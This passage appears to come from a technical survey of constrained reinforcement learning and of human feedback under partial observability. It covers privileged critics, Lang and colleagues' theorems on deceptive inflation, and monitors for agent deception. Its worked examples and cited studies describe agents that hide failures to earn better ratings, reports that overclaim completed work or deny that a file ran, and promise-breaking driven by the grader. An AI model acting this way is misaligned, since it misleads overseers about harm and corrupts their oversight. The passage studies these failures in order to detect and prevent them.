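Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, apply privileged information to constrained problems in simulation. The robot acts on small camera images, while its critics also receive information such as the positions of hazards and the robot's speed. A multiplier keeps the average cost of a run near a limit of 2. They compared this with copying a privileged teacher:

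| Task | Copied teacher: reward, cost | PIGDreamer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching goals | 6.59, 4.54 | 11.61, 1.31 |
| Car, reaching goals | 11.74, 3.08 | 17.37, 0.93 |
| Racing car, reaching goals | 10.21, 3.47 | 10.99, 1.17 |
| Simple robot, pushing a box | 12.26, 12.37 | 17.10, 1.15 |
| Simple robot, pressing buttons | 6.77, 11.12 | 5.97, 2.01 |

The copied teacher exceeded the cost limit of 2 in every task, which is consistent with the cave example. PIGDreamer's own safety is less certain than the table suggests, because in a separate comparison with the same limit, Huang and colleagues report that it had costs of 4.2 for the car, 6.8 for the racing car and 12.5 for the buttons.

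On three harder tasks with walking robots, PIGDreamer earned an average reward of 10.68, compared with 4.52 for a similar method without privileged information. Its average cost was also higher, at 4.59 versus 4.24, so the privileged information increased reward without making the robots safer.

Most of the benefit depended on training the actor's internal state to resemble the privileged one. When Huang and colleagues stopped this training but kept the privileged critics, little of the improvement over training without privileged information remained. This agrees with the wax experiment, where the improvement came from predicting the hidden quantity. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) also notes that a large gap between what the critic and the actor observe can limit what the actor learns from reward alone.

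Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument for privileged critics is weaker. They average, over the belief, the best value achievable from each state when the agent can see it, and show that this average is at least as high as the best value under partial observation. But an agent could achieve that average only if it were about to see the state. Suppose the rover loses 0.4 of reward per unit of damage and has no sensor. The average of the sighted values is 11, while the rover can earn at most 10. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods underestimate risk, but their proof treats cost as something the agent maximises. The sighted rover has an expected cost of 0, which would be a dangerous estimate for a rover that cannot see. In practice, their critics estimate the costs of the actual policy, so the algorithm does not depend on this argument.

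*MUJICA* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a physical four-legged robot with wheels to drive, climb and get up after a fall without a camera. The policy acts on readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. In simulation, a reward critic and a cost critic also receive the robot's true speed, collisions and distance from the ground. One cost counts motors that exceed their torque limit, which falls as the motor turns faster, and another counts collisions of the upper and lower legs. A fixed penalty applies whenever an expected cost exceeds its limit.

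In simulation, over 90% of recorded thigh-joint torques were outside the permitted range without the motor constraint, compared with less than 3.5% with it. On the real robot, the protection system that responds to excessive current or overheating never activated, even when the robot climbed onto a platform one metre high.

These results support training with accurate motor limits, but they provide little evidence about hidden costs. The policy already has the commands and joint readings needed to compute a motor's torque almost exactly. The collisions are harder for the policy to detect, and Li and colleagues give no violation figures for them. They also do not report how often the real motors exceeded their torque limits, which could happen without triggering the protection system. Both versions in the simulated comparison had privileged critics, so the fall from 90% to 3.5% measures the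 effect of the constraint, not of the critics' extra information. The critics receive the current state and readings but not the actor's memory, so the bias that Baisero and Amato describe could still be present.

### What the simulator cannot settle

Measuring cost more accurately does not change the type of limit placed on it. Huang et al. and Li et al. both limit the average total cost. An agent trained on true damage can therefore still destroy itself under an average limit, and it still has an incentive to leave its sensor off under a recursive limit.

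A simulator does make other limits easier to check. The engineer can count how many runs contain a violation, and about 3,000 runs without one would support a limit of 0.1%. The engineer can also average the damage over only the runs in which the sensor read "rocky". Rare histories need more runs. Collecting 1,000 examples of a history with a probability of 0.001 would take about a million runs.

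All these figures describe harm in the simulator. Suppose 10% of the real tunnels without rocks contain soft sand, which causes the same damage as rocks and which the sensor cannot distinguish from smooth ground. A rover that enters tunnel A only after a "smooth" reading has an expected damage of 1 in a simulator with no sand and 1.4 in real caves. Longer training in that simulator would not reveal the difference. Li and colleagues vary friction, weight and motor strength during training so that their policy can tolerate errors in those quantities, but this protects only against errors that someone thought to include.

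Once the agent is in use, the true cost is no longer available to adjust the multiplier. Li and colleagues' robot has a protection system that can detect an overheating motor, but a kitchen robot with only an ordinary camera has no comparable way to check its wax. Its owner could fit infrared cameras to a random sample of robots to inspect them. Otherwise, the owner would have to use the same images as the robot to judge whether the wax had overheated.

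## When harm is judged by a person who sees only part of it

An owner who judges a kitchen robot from the robot's camera images sees as much as the robot does. In the setting Lang and colleagues study, the agent sees the full state, but the person judging it sees only part of it. Their agent learns by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of runs, a model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to score well under that model.

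### How good a run looks

Let s be the full sequence of states in a run, and G(s) its true total reward. The person sees only a record o = O(s), such as a log file, and has a belief B(s′|o) about which run produced it. To them, the run is worth

V(o) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′),

where the sum is over all runs s′. When they compare two records, they prefer o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability, and β sets how reliably the person picks the record they think is better.

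With enough comparisons, a learner can invert σ and recover V up to a constant. If the learner assumes that the person saw everything, it takes V(O(s)) to be the true value of run s. Training then maximises

J_obs(π) = E[V(O(s))] instead of J(π) = E[G(s)],

with both averages taken over the runs of policy π. J_obs is how good the policy looks and J is how good it is. The derivation assumes that the same states always produce the same record.

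### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each run, the person's overestimate is E⁺ = max(0, V − G) and their underestimate is E⁻ = max(0, G − V). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻, to define two faults relative to a truly optimal policy π*:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ than π* and also looks better.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than π* but is truly worse.

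Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. For example, a PhD student spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem concerns a policy π′ that looks as good as any policy can but is not truly optimal. If π* does not look as good as π′, then π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ = V − G in every run. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

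Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π′ looks better than π* and is worse, the right-hand side is larger for π′. The left-hand side must be larger too, so

[Ē⁺(π′) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π′)] > 0.

At least one bracket is therefore positive. A positive value in the first means deceptive inflation, and in the second, overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. Compared with π*, π′ must gain at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true reward. The theorem classifies possible failures but does not establish how often they occur in training. It also implies nothing about intentions, since a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing the person's beliefs.

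### Two installation tasks

In the first of two worked examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. The agent can also suppress error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because the person dislikes concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after installing the drivers.

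Suppose a person who sees this log suspects a hidden failure with probability p. They would value the run at 1 − p(5 + r), and a run with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. They would therefore rate hiding failures above logging them whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training favours concealment unless the person is more than 83% sure that a log that reports no failure is hiding one.

If the chance of success is between zero and one third, the agent should stop after the drivers, but it does not learn to do so at any level of suspicion. When suspicion is low, it learns to make the attempt and hide any failure. When suspicion is high, it learns to make the attempt with full logging, because stopping would look like a hidden failure.

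In the second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The normal log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. A verbose log shows the success but subtracts 1 if the installation works, because the person finds it tedious to read. With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try installing NumPy with normal logging, which earns 3 on average.

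If the person thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, stopping looks worth 5.5, so the agent stops and earns 1. If they think the chance is only 10%, the agent uses the verbose log and earns 2.5. The predicted switch between these two choices is at 30%.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated person who follows their model of choice exactly. As they varied the person's beliefs and the penalties, the CUDA agent always switched where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent did too, except in four cases where it used the verbose log although the theory predicted it would stop. These tests check the calculations but don't show whether real people judge logs this way.

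Some evidence comes from an early experiment with real people, which Lang and Forré (2025) describe in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The participants watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the participants thought it was grasping the ball and gave it positive feedback.

### A limit on apparent harm

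The same reasoning applies to a safety cost. If C(s) is the true cost of a run, the person assigns its record an apparent cost

K(o) = Σ B(s′|o) C(s′),

and a limit based on their judgments requires E[K(O(s))] ≤ ĉ. Suppose a failed installation costs 5, whether or not the agent hides it, and a person who sees a silent log suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.2. The apparent cost of a silent log is then 0.2 × 5 = 1. With a limit of 1, an agent could fail and hide it in every run, at a true average cost of 5.

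The table compares three agents, assuming that half of all attempts succeed and that every success appears in the log.

| Agent | True average cost | Apparent average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and logs failures | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides failures | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Never tries | 0 | 1 |

A cost limit of 1 rules out the agent that logs its failures but allows the one that hides them, although both do the same harm. A limit of 0.75 would also rule out the agent that never tries, which is the only one that does no harm. To meet that limit, that agent would have to spend effort proving that nothing had gone wrong, a form of overjustification that arises from costs.

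The true average cost minus the apparent average cost equals the average harm the person misses minus the average harm they wrongly suspect. If a policy's apparent average cost is within the limit but its true average cost exceeds it, the average harm the person misses must be at least as large as the excess. The Lagrange multiplier does not correct this, because it rises only while the apparent cost is above the limit.

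Changing the type of limit does not generally help either. A silent log also meets a recursive limit of 1 and a 20% limit on the suspected probability of failure. An almost-sure constraint would work as long as the person never completely rules out harm that has occurred, but in this example it would forbid every silent log, even if the agent had done nothing.

A designer could instead assign each record the cost of the worst harm consistent with it. The apparent cost would then never be below the true cost, so any policy that met the apparent limit would also meet the true one. But every silent log would have an apparent cost of 5, so with a limit of 1 the agent could leave a silent log in at most a fifth of its runs.

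### Why the person's belief falls behind

If an agent's model is correct, its belief cost matches the true cost on average, because its belief accounts for how it acts. In Lang and colleagues' setting, the agent knows the true state, so the two costs are equal. The person's belief, however, stays the same while training changes the policy. The person's 0.2 estimate that a silent log hides a failure may have been accurate at first, when one in five did. After training produces the agent that tries and hides failures, every silent log hides one.

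Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the person knows the exact policy and how the world works, and updates by Bayes' rule. In the table, such a person would assign a cost of 5 to each silent log from the agent that hides failures. The agent's apparent average cost would be 2.5, the same as its true average cost. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic.

Regular audits could help raters judge more accurately. After each round of training, an auditor could examine a random sample of the logs that report no failure and tell the raters how many hid one. Hiding failures would lose its advantage only after the audit. If the agent then stopped hiding failures, the raters would still suspect it until the next audit.

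### Learned costs for language models

Some methods for training language models already limit a cost learned from human judgments. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, is the basis for several of them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, it collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. These train a reward model r(x,y) and a cost model c(x,y), where x is a prompt and y a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting problem:

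maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that this gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds one. Another successor limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates text.

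These improvements control the cost model's scores more tightly, but the scores can be no better than the raters' judgments they are based on. This may matter little for an insult, because the rater can read everything relevant. A response that recommends a plausible but dangerous dose of medicine can look harmless to a rater who does not know the right dose. An agent's final message can leave out even more, because the harm may be in files that the rater never opens.

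### What no amount of feedback can reveal

If the designer knows what the person believes after seeing each record, the learner can allow for it. It looks for rewards that would explain the person's choices once averaged over those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on their two installation tasks with r = 1 for concealment:

| Task, chance of success and belief about silence | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best policy |
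|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; failure suspected at 50% | Try, hide failures | Try, hide failures | Try, log failures |
| CUDA, 10%; failure suspected at 90% | Try, log failures | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50%; success believed at 90% | Stop after Python | Try, normal log | Try, normal log |
| NumPy, 50%; success believed at 10% | Try, verbose log | Try, normal log | Try, normal log |

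The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. More data would not have fixed the remaining case. Lang and colleagues prove that two value functions G and G̃ lead to the same choices for every pair of records exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + constant,

where G′ averages to zero under every belief the person could form and can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, perfect feedback determines G up to a constant. Otherwise no amount of feedback can distinguish G from G̃.

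In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the person thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Adding 100 to the value of a success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the value of a success without it would leave all the person's choices unchanged, so a learner could conclude that suppressing errors is valuable. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in the other CUDA case to luck, since the same ambiguity was present.

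The NumPy task has no ambiguity in the values the learner infers, even though a silent log can mean either a successful installation or stopping after Python. Other logs each have only one explanation, and the learner can use them to work out the rewards that determine the value of stopping after Python. It can then infer the value of a silent success from the person's judgment of the silent log.

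Ambiguity affects costs in the same way. If people always consider two kinds of harm equally likely when they see a record, a model that assigns a cost of 10 to one and 0 to the other fits their judgments as well as a model that assigns 5 to each. A limit based on the first model could allow unlimited harm of the kind it assigns a cost of 0.

Ambiguity about the reward can produce worse policies than uncorrected feedback does. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, some rewards that fit all the feedback lead to policies even worse than those that maximise J_obs.

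In another of their examples, the person cannot correct standard RLHF by changing how they rate. Success and not trying leave the same record, and trying carries a small risk of visible failure. If the person rates the shared record above failure, the agent learns not to try, and if they rate failure higher, it learns to fail. To teach the agent to try, the person would need a record that distinguishes success from not trying.

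### Modelling what people believe

Lang and colleagues also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. But whether an error is small enough depends on the cost limit. For example, if not trying costs 0 and the designer thinks people suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.3 when the real figure is 0.2, the designer will infer from an apparent cost of 1 that each hidden failure costs 1 / 0.3 = 3.33, when the true cost is 5. With a limit of 1, the agent could then fail in 30% of runs, at a true average cost of 1.5.

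People are also unlikely to have a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Each run has a true strength for each feature, and the person watching has a belief about those strengths. If the designer knows that the people watching the robot hand believed it had grasped the ball, the designer can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping, and reward real grasps in training.

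The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all records are varied enough to separate every feature that could affect the value of a run. The designer can use a richer model instead of the person's exact list of features, as long as a linear translation can turn the model's features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs about each record. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, but their work is theoretical. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand do not transfer to agents that work in open-ended language.

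### Waiting for the consequences

A designer can also ask people to judge a run after they have seen what it led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a shopping chatbot that knows each product's features, but the customer does not. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. A chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation can get high ratings by claiming that a product has the feature when it doesn't.

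In RLHS, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before a simulated evaluator gives feedback. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so exaggeration cannot make a bad purchase turn out well.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. True utility was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

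| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that monitored only those ratings would not have noticed the difference. This is good evidence that real people can miss harm that training on immediate feedback encourages, although the training used simulated customers.

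The method works best when outcomes appear quickly and are easy to recognise. A customer soon discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution, but a failed CUDA installation goes unnoticed until someone tries to use CUDA. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences may need a more adaptive simulation.

### When hiding information helps the person

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that forbidding agents from hiding anything, a natural response to these problems, would sometimes make a good assistant worse. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person fully knows, and the assistant tries to achieve that goal rather than earn good ratings.

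In such a game, the assistant may have good reason to reveal its errors. In one example, logging is off and an installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does not run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the average value rises from 0 to 0.5.

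In another example, the person chooses from a list of ten software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible. The assistant's best option is to remove the incompatible versions, although this hides part of the list. A person who knows the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send unlimited messages, there is always an optimal solution in which it doesn't hide anything the person would otherwise see. They doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

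In less comfortable cases, the assistant may misrepresent one of two machines and see which one a person picks, to find out whether they prefer one type of processor. It may also offer a short summary instead of a full manual because people make fewer mistakes with the summary. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person who makes a certain kind of random error averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

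A person who knows the assistant's policy can avoid systematic errors in their beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they see, though they will be less certain. Rules about disclosure should therefore cover how an agent selects what it shows, as well as individual omissions. But these results concern assistants that already share the person's goal, and an agent that hides failures to earn better ratings could also claim that it isn't misleading anyone.

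### Agents that write their own reports

People who use AI agents often judge them by reports the agents wrote. In 5,115 sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of this omission is summarising. Reports were about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

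Misleading omissions are more serious. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents given files they were required to read left at least one unopened in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on these incomplete runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs with such claims.

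*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed files in agents' workspaces that could run in place of the software modules they imitated. The agents ran them in 62 trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. One agent reported that the file had never run, but independent logs recorded 19 executions.

None of these figures shows that training caused the omissions. An agent might overlook a file or lose track of its work without learning that silence earns better ratings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers more direct evidence about the cause. Researchers gave versions of a language model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A version from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded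 finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for a version from late in training, which broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's willingness to falsify a report also depended more on these beliefs than the early version's did.

Automated judges can be misled too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simulator that was trained to predict what an agent would observe and raised its scores by adding assurances of success. Its predictions were no more accurate, so this was deceptive inflation with a model as the judge instead of a person.

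### Checking the log and the world

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should read the full record of an agent's actions. An evaluator who judges only the outcome can miss that an agent completed its task by breaking a company's rules. But some harm does not appear in the record either. An agent might email a document to the right group, and its log would look routine even if the group included someone outside the company.

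In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) measured how much a judge misses when it sees only one kind of evidence. The judges used the same language model and definitions of harm. One read the agent's actions and final message. Another could not see these but could inspect the files and accounts the agent left behind.

| Evidence | Harm found in file and browser tasks (66 cases) | Harm found in OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks (61 cases) |
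|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | 53% | 67% |
| State of the world | 91% | 64% |
| Either judge reports harm | 94% | 77% |

The judge that inspected the world missed some cases in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but left no lasting change. It also missed a deletion because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Setia and colleagues deliberately varied how the harm occurred in the file and browser tasks, so the percentages do not estimate how often judges miss harm in ordinary use.

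Combining the verdicts also raises more false alarms. In 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the judge that read the record raised 6 and the judge that inspected the world raised 14, so their combination raised between 14 and 20. A single judge with access to both kinds of evidence was not a good substitute. On OS-Harm it gathered about half as much evidence as the judge that could only inspect the world, and it missed more harm.

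An agent can also learn what a fixed judge overlooks, so Li and colleagues train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the whole run and either describes a deception or reports none. A separate verifier scores the monitor c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a mistake. The agent's payoff is its apparent reward minus λ times the monitor's score.

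Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for deception always exceeds the agent's possible gain, then in every equilibrium the monitor exposes any deception and the agent avoids it. If the verifier is imperfect, its average error must also stay below c/2. Right and wrong reports differ by at least c, so errors this small cannot reverse their order. The penalty must also meet a somewhat stricter condition. To set λ, the designer has to know roughly how much an agent could gain by deceiving the evaluator.

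In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved the rate of completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in online shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

The proof assumes that the monitor sees every state of the world and every action. A monitor that reads only a transcript of an agent's actions could not detect the outsider in the email group unless it also had the membership list.
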